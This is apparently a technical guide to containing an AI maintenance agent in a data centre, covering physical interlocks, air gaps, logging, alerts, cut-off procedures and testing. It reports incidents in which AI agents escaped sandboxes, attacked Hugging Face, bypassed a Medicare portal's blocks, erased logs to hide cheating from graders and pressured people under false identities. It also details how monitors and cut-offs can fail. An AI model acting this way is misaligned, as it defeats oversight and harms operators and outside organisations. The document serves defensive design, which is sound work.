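Key switches can confuse even the people who use them. On the refinery's type of controller, "Run" normally rejects changes from outside, while "Remote" blocks new programs but lets other computers change the values that the program uses. On some controllers from another manufacturer, Rockwell, "Remote" lets an engineer switch to programming mode from a computer, so a key left in that position does not physically prevent reprogramming. Dragos' *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)* reports that the network modules in the refinery's type of safety system have flaws an attacker could exploit even with the key in "Run".

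The official advice is to take the key out and lock it away, show an alarm whenever a controller is in programming mode, and keep the controllers in locked cabinets. The FBI adds that changing the key's position should require a formal procedure and that the keys should be audited regularly. Jeffries and colleagues also recommend protection that depends less on programmable controllers, such as pressure relief valves, which an attacker can't reprogram over a network, and safety circuits built from relays (electrically operated switches).

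### Air gaps, one-way links and manual disconnects

An air-gapped computer or network has no cable or wireless link to any other. The gap blocks network traffic but not objects that people carry across. Stuxnet, malware that researchers discovered in 2010, crossed air gaps on removable drives, according to Jeffries and colleagues. It carried out the later stages of its attack only where it found the specific equipment it targeted. Public reports suggest that it damaged Iran's nuclear programme by altering the code that controlled centrifuges. The attackers therefore didn't need a live connection to the equipment.

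ICS-CERT and the FBI recommend scanning all removable media before use on a safety network. Scanning helps but can miss previously unknown malware. CISA, the FBI and DOE go further and advise against allowing any device that also connects to other networks, including suppliers' laptops. This is safer but less convenient, because the safety network still needs updates.

The data centre's robot handles removable media all day. If it moved a drive from an isolated machine to a connected one, data would cross the air gap without any network traffic. Staff should therefore load the robot with new, blank drives from sealed packs. The robot should drop old drives through a slot into a locked bin that its arm can't reach into.

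A one-way link, or data diode, lets data travel in only one direction. In a typical design, one side has a light source and the other has only a light sensor, so nothing can travel back. The FBI recommends such links for applications that need data from a safety system. The hall could use one to send temperature readings to the agent, and the agent could not send commands back through it.

One-way links have two main weaknesses. The receiver can't report that a reading is missing, so the agent might act on an old temperature unless each reading has a timestamp and the software rejects stale ones. People also tend to add a second, two-way connection for remote maintenance, which removes the one-way protection. An inward link for updates keeps data from leaking out but can still deliver malware.

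A manual disconnect is a switch or plug for cutting power or a network connection by hand. It is the simplest barrier, but it can fail. Many servers have two power supplies, so pulling one cable leaves them running, and a backup battery may keep a whole rack going after someone turns off the main switch. Staff under pressure may pull the wrong cable if the labels are poor. Each disconnect should have a label that a new employee can understand, and staff should check that using it turns the equipment off.

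### Keys, power cuts and fires in the data centre

These rules lead to different arrangements for each kind of equipment:

| Equipment | Who holds the key | In a power cut | In a fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cage locks | The duty technician has a mechanical key | Cages stay locked from outside, but a handle inside still opens them | The inside handle still works, and firefighters have a master key |
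| Exit doors | Nobody needs a key to leave | Doors open from inside by hand | Doors open from inside by hand |
| Power switches | The shift supervisor has the key that enables remote control | Switches keep their last position | A person can cut power to the whole hall by hand |
| Robot | Whoever is in the aisle has the trapped key | Brakes hold the arm, and it doesn't restart by itself | The robot stops, and people can push its arm aside |

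Saltzer and Schroeder call a default "fail-safe" if it denies access, but locksmiths call a lock "fail-safe" if it opens when it loses power. They call a lock that stays shut "fail-secure". The company could therefore order fail-safe cage locks for better security and get cages that open in every power cut.

The cages can be fail-secure only because their inside handles are mechanical. Otherwise, a cage big enough to step into could trap someone. Fire codes generally require that people can leave a building without a key or special knowledge. No command from the agent should be able to prevent this, and the agent needs no connection to the exit doors.

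An AI agent needs no access to the fire alarm. In many buildings, the alarm automatically releases electrically locked doors, so an agent that could set it off could unlock those doors indirectly, even if its permissions covered none of them. The alarm should release the exits but leave the cages locked, since anyone inside a cage can get out using the handle.

The agent has no permission to use the power switches, but it might reach them through the ticket service and the automation server. A key-operated selector on the power panel can block this route. In its "local" position, it disconnects the wires that carry remote commands, so only someone standing at the panel can switch off a machine. The selector must physically break the circuit. If it only sets the panel's software to ignore remote commands, anyone who can change the software can bypass it.

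While the selector stays on "local", a technician has to walk to the panel to restart a machine that freezes at night. If the company later decides that the agent should restart machines, it can wire the panel so that only one can be off at a time. A mistaken command could then take down one machine but not all 200.

### How a robot has to stop

The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was last revised in 2025. It distinguishes between a protective stop and an emergency stop. The agent is permitted only to send an ordinary stop command, which is neither of these and depends on the robot's software working properly.

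A protective stop protects people during normal operation. A safety device, such as the gate switch or a laser scanner that detects someone's legs, usually triggers it automatically. The robot may stop this way many times a day, and under some conditions may resume by itself once the area is clear. An emergency stop is for when something has already gone wrong. A person triggers it, usually with a large red button, and it must be reset by hand. After the reset, someone still has to start the robot separately.

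Stops also differ in when, or whether, the robot cuts power to its motors. It can cut the power immediately, or brake under control first. In some protective stops, the motors stay powered while a safety circuit checks that the arm remains still. A fast or heavily loaded arm may stop more smoothly if its motors help to brake it, so an immediate cut may not be the safest choice. The company should measure how far the arm travels while stopping, and place the scanner far enough away that a walking person can't reach the arm before it stops.

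Some robots accept a network command that clears a protective stop. This helps when a scanner has reacted to a cardboard box, but an agent that wrongly concluded the aisle was empty could use the command to restart the arm. The agencies would not leave this safety decision to a language model, so the agent should have no permission to clear protective stops or to change the robot's speed limits or the zones its scanner monitors. A technician should clear the stops from outside the aisle, in a place with a full view of it.

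The 2025 revision of the standard added requirements on cybersecurity where it affects a robot's safety. A certified robot can still be dangerous in a badly designed aisle, so the company has to assess the whole installation. It should also check whether other standards apply, especially if the arm is mounted on a mobile base.

### When the agent asks a person to act

An agent that can't open a cage can still ask someone to open it. In UK AISI's test, an agent used false identities to press a software maintainer to approve its code, and a similar request could be about a cable or a lock. Most physical requests will probably be honest. If the robot jams, the agent should ask a technician for help, and staff who ignored every request would leave it with one more task it can't complete. They need a quick way to check each one:

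1. Find the work order. It must come from a person or the monitoring software, and a note that the agent added to a ticket doesn't count.
2. Look at the equipment. If the agent reports a failed drive in machine 114, the drive's fault light should be on.
3. If the request goes beyond a routine job, call the person responsible for the agent, using a number from a printed list.
4. Do only what the work order covers, and record it.
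5. If any check fails, leave the equipment alone and report the request.

The second step follows advice from CISA and ASD's ACSC that operators learn to check AI output against other evidence, including their own senses. The third step uses a printed list because an agent that could edit the staff directory could direct a technician's call to a number of its choice. E&E News reports that when Petro Rabigh began sending login codes to its employees' phones, the attackers changed phone numbers in the company's contact lists and captured the codes. A familiar voice isn't proof of identity, because software can now imitate one.

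Requests that would remove a physical barrier need stricter treatment than repairs:

| Request from the agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Free the robot, which has jammed at cage 114 | Check the ticket, take the trapped key and free it |
| Open cage 87, which is not on the agent's list | Replace the drive by hand under a separate work order, and lock the cage afterwards |
| Connect the management network to the office network with a cable | Refuse unless two authorised people have approved it as a network change |
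| Carry a removed drive to a machine in another hall | Refuse unless two authorised people have approved it |
| Hold the gate switch closed while the robot finishes | Always refuse |

The cable and the drive come under dual control because either could open a path that the company's network rules are meant to block. Nobody should be able to approve holding the gate switch closed, because that would defeat the interlock while the robot is moving.

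If the agent can send email, it can also book an electrician or a courier from outside the company. An outsider will know less about the hall than the staff do and have little reason to question a job that someone appears to have ordered. Reception should admit a contractor only if a named employee expects the visit and stays with the visitor.

Staff will skip these checks if managers blame them for every delay. Waiting ten minutes for a phone call before replacing a drive does the company little harm, so managers should tell technicians in advance that they will never be in trouble for making the call. One person should also read all of the agent's physical requests each day, because a harmful job can be made up of harmless steps. One technician might leave a cable beside a cabinet on Monday and another might plug it in on Tuesday, neither knowing what the other had done.

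## Noticing a breach of scope and cutting off access

The agent can act on 200 machines within minutes, so reading its requests once a day is too slow to stop it. The company therefore needs records that software can check while the agent works, a rule for when to stop it, and a procedure for cutting off its access that a tired technician can follow at night.

### What to record

Every request the agent makes should leave an entry in a log, including requests that the system refuses. The entry for one restart might look like this:

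| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:17 UTC |
| Identity | Maintenance run 5821, for which the hall manager is responsible |
| Task | The ticket for machine 114 |
| Permission used | Restart machine 114 |
| Destination | Management interface of machine 114 |
| Approval | None needed, because the machine was idle |
| Result | Restarted, and responded after 94 seconds |

If a person approved the action, the log entry should name them and show what information they had. The entry should identify the token but not contain it, because otherwise anyone who can read the log could use the token.

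The systems that receive the agent's commands should write these entries and send them to a separate server, to which the agent must have no write access. If it did, it could delete, alter or forge entries, and investigators could not trust the rest. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or change their own outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that the graders and monitors used.

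The agent's own account of its work cannot replace this record. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down.

The log server can also make later changes visible. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint. If eᵢ is the i-th entry, the server stores

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint and all the later ones. Someone who controls the server could recalculate the whole chain, so the company should copy the latest fingerprint to another system every hour, under a different account.

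The chain can't reveal a command that nobody logged. To find one, the company can compare two records of the same traffic. If the gateway recorded 12 commands to a cage lock and the lock recorded 13, one command reached the lock without going through the gateway.

### Three levels of alert

A refused request and a stolen password need different responses:

| Level | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
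| Denied request | The agent asks to unlock cage 87, and the lock refuses | Record it, have the agent hand back the ticket, and review all denials daily |
| Unusual permitted action | The agent restarts machine 114 six times in ten minutes | Suspend the run and page someone |
| Confirmed breach | An administrator account appears that no person created | Start the cut-off immediately |

A denial means the control worked, and it often results from a misread ticket or a gap in the permissions. Repeated denials are more worrying. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet less than two days after three failed attempts. The company could treat a third denial on one ticket as an unusual action. It should do the same with any request to the log server or the identity service, since no ticket requires access to either.

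Unusual actions that an agent is permitted to take are the hardest to catch because no control blocks them. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several layers of Hugging Face's security software produced signals during the July intrusion, but the company did not connect them or raise their priority in time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to the correlation of such signals. Both accounts can be true if the correlation came late. The agents did much of their work over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

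False alarms make this level harder still. Suppose the monitoring software wrongly flags 1% of the agent's 400 daily requests, and the agent actually exceeds its scope once a year. Staff then receive four false alarms a day, or 1,460 for each real one. After a few months, they will reasonably expect every alert to be false.

One remedy is to add alerts that rarely have an innocent cause. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems. In the data centre, a tripwire could be a decoy credential that no task uses, so any attempt to use it is strong evidence of a breach.

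Software can also monitor the reasoning a model writes while it works, as OpenAI now does in its tests and training. The reasoning available to the monitors may not fully explain why the model acted, so the company should treat this monitoring as an extra source of alerts. It does not replace the log or limit what the agent can do.

### The 30-minute rule

At OpenAI, the most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment at once. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

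The new rule reverses the burden of proof. If OpenAI's system had classed the alert as severe, the on-call staff who let a run continue on 27 June would have needed proof that the alert was false.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered, so an hour could pass before a pause even if everyone met their deadlines. The company is building software to end a test automatically if the people it pages don't respond within "a short period of time", but it hasn't said how long that is.

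This kind of automatic stop does not help if someone acknowledges the alert and then hesitates, as happened at OpenAI in September. A safer design would stop the run at the deadline unless a named person had recorded why the alert was false.

The maintenance agent needs a stricter rule than OpenAI's. Its software should suspend the run as soon as an unusual action occurs, and staff can then use the half hour to decide whether the run may continue. A late drive replacement costs the company very little, while pausing a large training run costs OpenAI much more, which may explain why OpenAI gives staff time to investigate first.

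### What half an hour can cost

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the July intrusion. The first took place at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to its post-mortem, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That is 107 hours and 46 minutes, or 6,466 minutes, so the average rate was

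17,600 ÷ 6,466 ≈ 2.72 actions a minute,

and a delay of half an hour would allow

2.72 × 30 ≈ 82 actions.

An agent restarting machines at that rate would get through 82 of the hall's 200 before the deadline.

The average is misleading because the agents worked in bursts. The daily totals that noze reports give very different results for the same delay:

| Day | Actions | Average in half an hour |
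|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 88 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 24 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 160 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 81 |
| 13 July, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 40 |

Agents took nearly seven times as many actions per half hour on 11 July as on 10 July, and the daily figures don't show bursts within each day. Alerts are also more likely during a burst, because that is when agents do most of the things that set off alarms. The overall average therefore probably understates how much agents can do before a slow response stops them.

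Actions also differ in how much harm they do. At 22:43 UTC on 11 July, one stolen credential gave the agents administrator access to several clusters. Stopping them a minute earlier would have mattered more than preventing hundreds of failed requests the day before. The count of actions combines many agents working at once and includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

### Cutting off the maintenance agent

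The company should write the cut-off order down in advance and make each step possible without the agent's cooperation:

1. Stop new jobs. Close the ticket queue to the agent and block new runs and sub-agents, or a new run may pick up the same ticket with a new token.
2. Block its network at the firewall outside its virtual machine. This makes every credential on that machine useless at once, including any that staff don't know about.
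3. Revoke its tokens, including those it passed to sub-agents, and stop renewing its certificate.
4. Remove any accounts it created. Staff should disable them first and delete them later, so that investigators can see what the accounts did.
5. Bring the machinery to a safe state. A technician goes to the hall, confirms that the robot has stopped and locks any open cage.
6. Preserve the evidence. Copy the virtual machine's disk and memory, along with the logs, before anyone rebuilds a system.

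This order applies when nobody is in immediate danger. If the robot is moving near a person, someone should press the emergency stop first. If there are enough staff, a technician can walk to the hall while a colleague works through the first four steps.

Preserving evidence comes last, but the earlier steps must not destroy it. The company normally deletes the agent's virtual machine when a ticket closes, so the step that stops new jobs should also suspend that deletion.

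Investigators also need a way to analyse what they have preserved. Hugging Face used AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. An operator should choose and test such a model before an incident.

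### Access that outlasts a token

Revoking one token removes only the access that depends on that token. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. They also ended six workloads that the models had started and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used as message boards. Revoking a single run's token would have left all of these in place.

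If someone has stolen the key that signs tokens, the company has to replace the key, which also cancels the valid tokens of every other agent that relies on it. Deleting accounts doesn't cancel tokens that belong to no account, such as the year-long anonymous ones that OpenAI's package service issued.

Staff can find all the access that might still work after a cutoff with the same method they use for network paths. They start with the credentials the agent held, keep adding every account, token or secret that anything on the list could have created or read, and then cancel everything on it. They shouldn't limit the list to credentials found in a quick search of the logs. At Hugging Face, a simple search found only a quarter of the secrets that a fuller analysis later recovered, according to noze.

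The maintenance agent's list should be short because its 11 permissions don't let it create accounts or read secrets. With the hall administrators' 240 permissions, it could have created accounts that created others.

Other copies of the agent may also still be running. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all workloads using the research model's family, but later found another version receiving little traffic, which they shut down on 29 July. The company should therefore compare its registry of agents with what is actually running before it declares the cut-off complete.

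### When an abrupt stop is dangerous

Cutting off an agent doesn't put the equipment it was using into a safe condition. Some jobs are more dangerous half finished than either before they start or after they end:

| Job in progress | Danger of an abrupt stop | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is carrying a drive | The arm could drop the drive or block the aisle | The robot's own controller halts the arm, and brakes hold it |
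| Machine 114 is installing low-level software | The machine may not start again if it loses power | The machine finishes the installation without the agent, and staff leave its power on |
| The agent has retired one of two drives that hold the same data | The data has no second copy until someone finishes the job | The cut-off alerts a technician, who replaces the drive by hand |

When a company cuts off an agent's access, the equipment's own controllers or a technician should finish the job, following the stopping procedure the company has written for that kind of work. The agent should not tidy up before it stops, even though it knows what it was doing, because the company no longer trusts its actions.

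The last row also shows why staff need to know which jobs were open. They can find this in the log, unless the cut-off has also disconnected the log server.

### Who can stop the agent and who can restart it

Any technician on duty should be able to stop the agent without anyone else's approval. Restarting it should require two authorised people, at least one of whom is not under pressure to clear the ticket queue. The rule for restarting is stricter because a premature restart can repeat the incident, while an unnecessary stop delays a few repairs.

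OpenAI plans to decide in advance who can pause or end activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a return to service. It has not said publicly who will hold each power. After the July incident, it did not automatically allow even its lower-risk cybersecurity tests to resume.

Before a restart, the two people should know how the agent left its scope, have evidence that the route is closed, and confirm that staff have cancelled every credential on the list. Believing the problem is fixed is not enough, since OpenAI believed this when it resumed work in early July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

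If the two people disagree, the agent should stay off. Letting a manager overrule either of them would make dual control a formality.

### The Medicare portal and late notice

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. As part of an internal test, OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal refused some of the agent's requests and the agent found a way around the blocks (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

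The damage appears to have been small. The portal held only aggregated data, not patients' records. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file on the server. But the news took a long time to reach the people who needed it:

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to its discovery by OpenAI | 18 June to 11 August | 54 days |
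| From discovery to OpenAI's email | 11 August to 10 September | 30 days |
| From the email to the first sign that staff had seen it | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

The first two rows use the dates in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The last two come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

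OpenAI attributed the month between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking is reasonable because a false warning wastes the recipient's time, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning, marked as unconfirmed, while it continued to investigate. It would also have learned more by asking the portal's owner, Services Australia, to check its own logs.

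OpenAI sent its email to a public mailbox for reports of security flaws, and staff at Services Australia saw it during a daily check. The government was therefore responsible for part of the later delay. Albanese also said investigators would ask why the government's systems had not detected the break-in.

For 84 days, Services Australia did not know its portal had a flaw that other attackers could also have used. Evidence can also be lost when notice comes late, since an organisation that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had no record of the break-in by the time OpenAI wrote.

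The data-centre company should notify an outside organisation as soon as it has good reason to think that its agent has entered that organisation's systems or obtained its credentials. The first message should give the times, the network addresses involved, what the agent did, and whether any flaw it used may still be open. Staff should telephone a person as well as write, and keep trying until someone confirms receipt. Customers whose data the agent may have touched need the same prompt notice.

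Legal deadlines depend on the country and the kind of harm. In the European Union, for example, a company generally has 72 hours to tell a regulator about a breach of personal data after becoming aware of it. A rule limited to personal data would not have covered the Medicare case.

On 10 November, Australia's government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The recommendations set neither a reporting rule nor a start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out, although some news reports described mandatory reporting as a new obligation. OpenAI and Anthropic have told Australia's parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting and that notice is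 currently at their own discretion, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the government expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, but that the length of the reporting period is still unclear. The start of the period also matters. If it begins when a company discovers an incident, the rule would have shortened the 30 days that OpenAI took to send its email but not the 54 days before that. Such a rule could even reward companies for not looking for incidents, unless the law also requires them to monitor their agents and keep the records.

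## Testing the rules and judging whether they are enough

The company now has to test its rules for the agent's permissions, credentials, network and machinery, and its procedure for cutting the agent off. It can test a claim like "No job in this hall can reach the internet by any path", because one successful connection would prove it false, but "The agent has limited network access" is too vague to test.

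### Statements that a test can prove false

The company can rewrite most of its rules in this form:

| Rule | Testable statement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stays off the internet | No job in this hall can reach the internet by any path | From inside a job's virtual machine, try to contact a server the company owns elsewhere, through every service the job can use |
| The agent works only on the machine in its ticket | A token for machine 114 can't restart any other machine | Use the token to send a restart command to a spare machine |
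| Access ends with the job | No system accepts the token 30 minutes after the ticket closes | Close a test ticket, wait, and try the token on each system |
| Nobody can widen access alone | One administrator account can't add a permission | Try to add a harmless permission from one account |
| The robot can't move near people | The motors have no power while the gate is open, whatever the command | With the aisle empty, open the gate, send a command and measure the voltage |
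| Staff can cut the agent off | A technician on the night shift can end all its access within ten minutes | Hold an unannounced drill |

None of these tests depends on the model's behavior, because the tester sends the forbidden command with the agent's own credential and checks whether the system refuses it. A weak barrier therefore can't pass just because the agent is well behaved. This works only if permissions are separate from the agent's decisions. In its October principles for agent identity, NIST calls for that separation and warns that "guardrails alone are insufficient", Biometric Update reports.

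A bug in the tester's program can make every attempt to reach the internet fail, so the hall looks secure even if it isn't. The tester should first run the program on a machine that is allowed online and confirm that it connects.

The words "by any path" make the internet statement hard to establish, because testers can try only the paths they think of. The reachability calculation for the network covers every recorded link but misses unrecorded ones, so the company needs both methods. OpenAI's July repairs closed the known flaws in its package service, but agents then got out through another flaw that nobody had known about. A test of the old flaws would have passed even though the internet statement was still false.

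### When to test again

Every test should pass before launch. After that, the company should repeat the tests that a change could affect:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, or more training of the old one | All runs that measure the agent's behaviour, counting from zero |
| New tool or permission | Permission tests for that tool, and the path calculation |
| New cable, service or firewall rule | All network tests |
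| Software update on a lock, robot or server | All tests of that device |
| Restart after an incident | Everything |

More training belongs on the list because it can change an agent's habits even if the model's name stays the same. OpenAI says the agents that built the second message board in July ran on a model it had trained while the first board was in use.

Tests at fixed intervals catch changes that nobody reported. Network tests take little enough effort to run every night. The company could test the interlock monthly, hold a cut-off drill every three months and bring in an outside reviewer once a year. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend regular third-party reviews of systems with privileged access.

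When restarting agents, the company can use NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), ten voluntary practices published with the National Security Agency and CISA. Before agents run again, operators should confirm that monitoring, logs, network allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

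### Staged access

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise giving an agent more access and autonomy in phases, and taking some back if it fails. For the maintenance agent, the phases might be:

| Stage | What the agent can do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy of the hall | Everything in its role, on simulated equipment | All barrier tests pass, and 3,000 runs have no breach |
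| 2. Advice only | Read real tickets and machine health, and propose actions that technicians carry out | 300 tickets with no proposal outside scope |
| 3. Supervised work | Carry out jobs, with a technician approving every action | 300 jobs with no breach, and an explanation for every refusal |
| 4. Normal work | Carry out jobs, with approval only for actions that could do serious harm | None, but a breach sends the agent back a stage |

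The company should set these thresholds before it sees any results, or somebody will lower them when the agent falls short. At stage 4, the agent still gets only 11 permissions for a drive replacement, because good behaviour doesn't justify granting a permission that the task doesn't need.

Success at one stage is weak evidence of how the agent will behave at the next. The agent has no access to cage locks at stage 2, so 300 clean tickets show little about how it will use them later. The agencies also warn that some AI systems have hidden their true capabilities and intentions. A gradual rollout can't rule this out, but it limits the company's losses if the agent behaves worse with more access.

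At six jobs a day, gathering evidence from 300 jobs takes 50 days, and gathering it from 3,000 takes 500 days. The company will probably have changed the model before 500 days have passed, so most large samples have to come from the copy of the hall.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent breaches its scope in a fraction p of runs, and each run is independent. The chance of seeing no breach in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

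(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With 300 clean runs, p is about 1%. If the true rate were 1% or more, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The maintenance agent does about 2,190 jobs a year, which gives these limits a practical meaning:

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the breach rate | Breaches a year at that limit |
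|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 208 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 22 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |

The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the runs don't show that. The company would need about 6,600 clean runs to support a claim that the rate is below one breach a year.

One breach in 300 runs would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. The company would presumably then fix the cause, but it would have to start the count again, because the other 299 runs tested a system that no longer exists.

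Before the runs begin, the company must also decide what counts as a breach. NIST defines a "control incident" as significant "uninstructed" actions by an agent that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this excludes successful prompt injections, because an action prompted by an attacker doesn't count as uninstructed. That may suit a study of the agent's own conduct, but the hall's owner should count both uninstructed actions and successful prompt injections. The owner should record requests that the controls refused separately, as near-misses.

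The formula also assumes that every run is a new test. Suppose the 300 runs consist of ten tickets repeated 30 times each, and the agent always handles a given ticket the same way. The company then has only ten tests, and the upper limit is 26%. The agencies warn that small changes in meaning can alter the results of agent tests, so varying the wording of the tickets helps.

### Calculating a rate from UK AISI's runs

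UK AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of its hacking test, a rate of 10/122 = 8.2%. A standard way to put a range around such a figure is the Wilson interval. With r for the observed rate, n for the number of runs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Entering r = 0.082 and n = 122 gives (0.0977 ± 0.0512)/1.0315, or about 4.5% to 14.4%.

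The calculation is correct, but the 8.2% doesn't describe any particular model because it combines seven of them. Mythos 5 alone took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, with an interval of about 11% to 35%. The five models with no unsanctioned actions had 44 runs in total, which supports only an upper limit of 6.6% for the group.

All these intervals are too narrow because later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol even used a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left in public. Ten runs with unsanctioned actions are therefore weaker evidence than ten separate decisions to break the rules would be.

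### Why a rate may not carry over

The 8.2% figure is unsuitable as an estimate for drive replacements because it comes from a hacking test with safety filters switched off. Even a rate the company measured in its own hall could be misleading in several ways.

A different model may have a different rate, whether it is better or worse at ordinary work. The agencies recommend testing an agent with different models, tools and levels of access, and with and without other agents.

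Longer tasks give the agent more chances to go wrong. If it has a 1% chance of a breach in each half hour, it has about an 18% chance of at least one over ten hours (1 − 0.99²⁰). The real figure could be higher, since an agent that has been stuck for nine hours may be more likely to commit a breach than one that has just started.

An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes an agent's reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet the agent still seems to have concluded that the developers it was targeting were part of the exercise. Recognising a test could make the measured rate too low if the agent behaves better when watched, or too high if it takes risks because it thinks nobody can be hurt. The company could put test tickets for spare machines in the ordinary queue and compare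 the results with those from the copy of the hall. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the copy.

The agencies say that current weaknesses in agent evaluations can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". This is a good reason to rely more on tests of barriers than on estimates of behaviour, because a firewall set to block a connection will do so whether or not the agent classifies the connection as a test.

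### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer who asks whether the agent is secure will get reassurance. These requests should produce evidence:

| Evidence | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | A list exported from the live systems, with a task step beside each permission | A policy document, or any permission that nobody can explain |
| Network paths | A current calculation and failed connection attempts, both covering indirect routes | A list of approved addresses |
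| Forbidden resources | Records of the log server, identity service and firewall refusing the agent's credential | An instruction in the agent's prompt |
| Credentials | A token from a closed ticket that no longer works | A shared key, or a token without an expiry date |
| Changes to access | A record of the system refusing a grant by one administrator | A rule that relies on administrators to follow it |
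| Behaviour | Every run on the current model, including runs that went wrong | "No problems seen", or results from an earlier model |
| Blocked tasks | Runs with impossible tickets, which the agent handed back | Only tickets that the agent could complete |
| Interlocks | A test in the past month with the gate open | A limit in the robot's ordinary software |
| Cut-off | A timed drill at night that also found sub-agents and created accounts | A procedure that nobody has rehearsed |
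| Logs | Every command on a day the reviewer picks matches a ticket | Gaps, or summaries that the agent wrote |
| Independence | The reviewer chose the tests and the period | The company chose them |

A failure on permissions, network paths, forbidden resources or interlocks should keep the agent off until the company has fixed the problem. The reviewer shouldn't average the results, because passing ten other tests doesn't make up for the agent having a route to the internet.

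It is easy to forget to include blocked tasks in the tests. After its own incident, UK AISI began checking that an agent can complete each task in its hacking tests by the intended route. This prevents accidentally impossible tasks, but the data centre also needs to test some deliberately impossible tasks, because it will sometimes give the agent tickets it can't complete.

A reviewer should be suspicious of a record with no failed tests, because serious testing of a complicated system usually finds problems. The company should be able to show what failed, how it was repaired and the later tests that passed. Old records can also be useful. UK AISI has scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behaviour, according to iTnews.

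### What outsiders require

In late 2026, much of the most detailed advice on agents' access is voluntary, and several of the binding rules deal with access only in part:

| Requirement | Binding? | Does it concern access? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's incident practices | No | Yes, in detail |
| NIST's control overlays for agents | Not for private companies | Yes |
| White House accord | No | In one clause, on unintended access to systems |
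| Illinois's audit law | Yes, for the companies it covers | Only as far as an audit examines access controls |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but some duties start later | Partly, through logs, human oversight and security |
| EU NIS2 directive | Yes, for many data-centre operators | Yes, though not specifically for AI agents |

In its incident practices, NIST tells operators to apply least privilege, send network traffic through a monitored gateway and have people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but NIST says they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Parnes, writing from a security vendor's perspective in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), argues that the practices leave other organisations exposed to break-ins by agents. The practices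 include notifying affected parties, but only after the damage has occurred.

The overlays adapt SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of AI system. NIST has proposed one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. The overlays could eventually give auditors a common checklist.

The White House accord of 29 September commits Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia to internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The controls should ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could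 pass very different audits. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a line saying it may "make sense to codify these steps" later.

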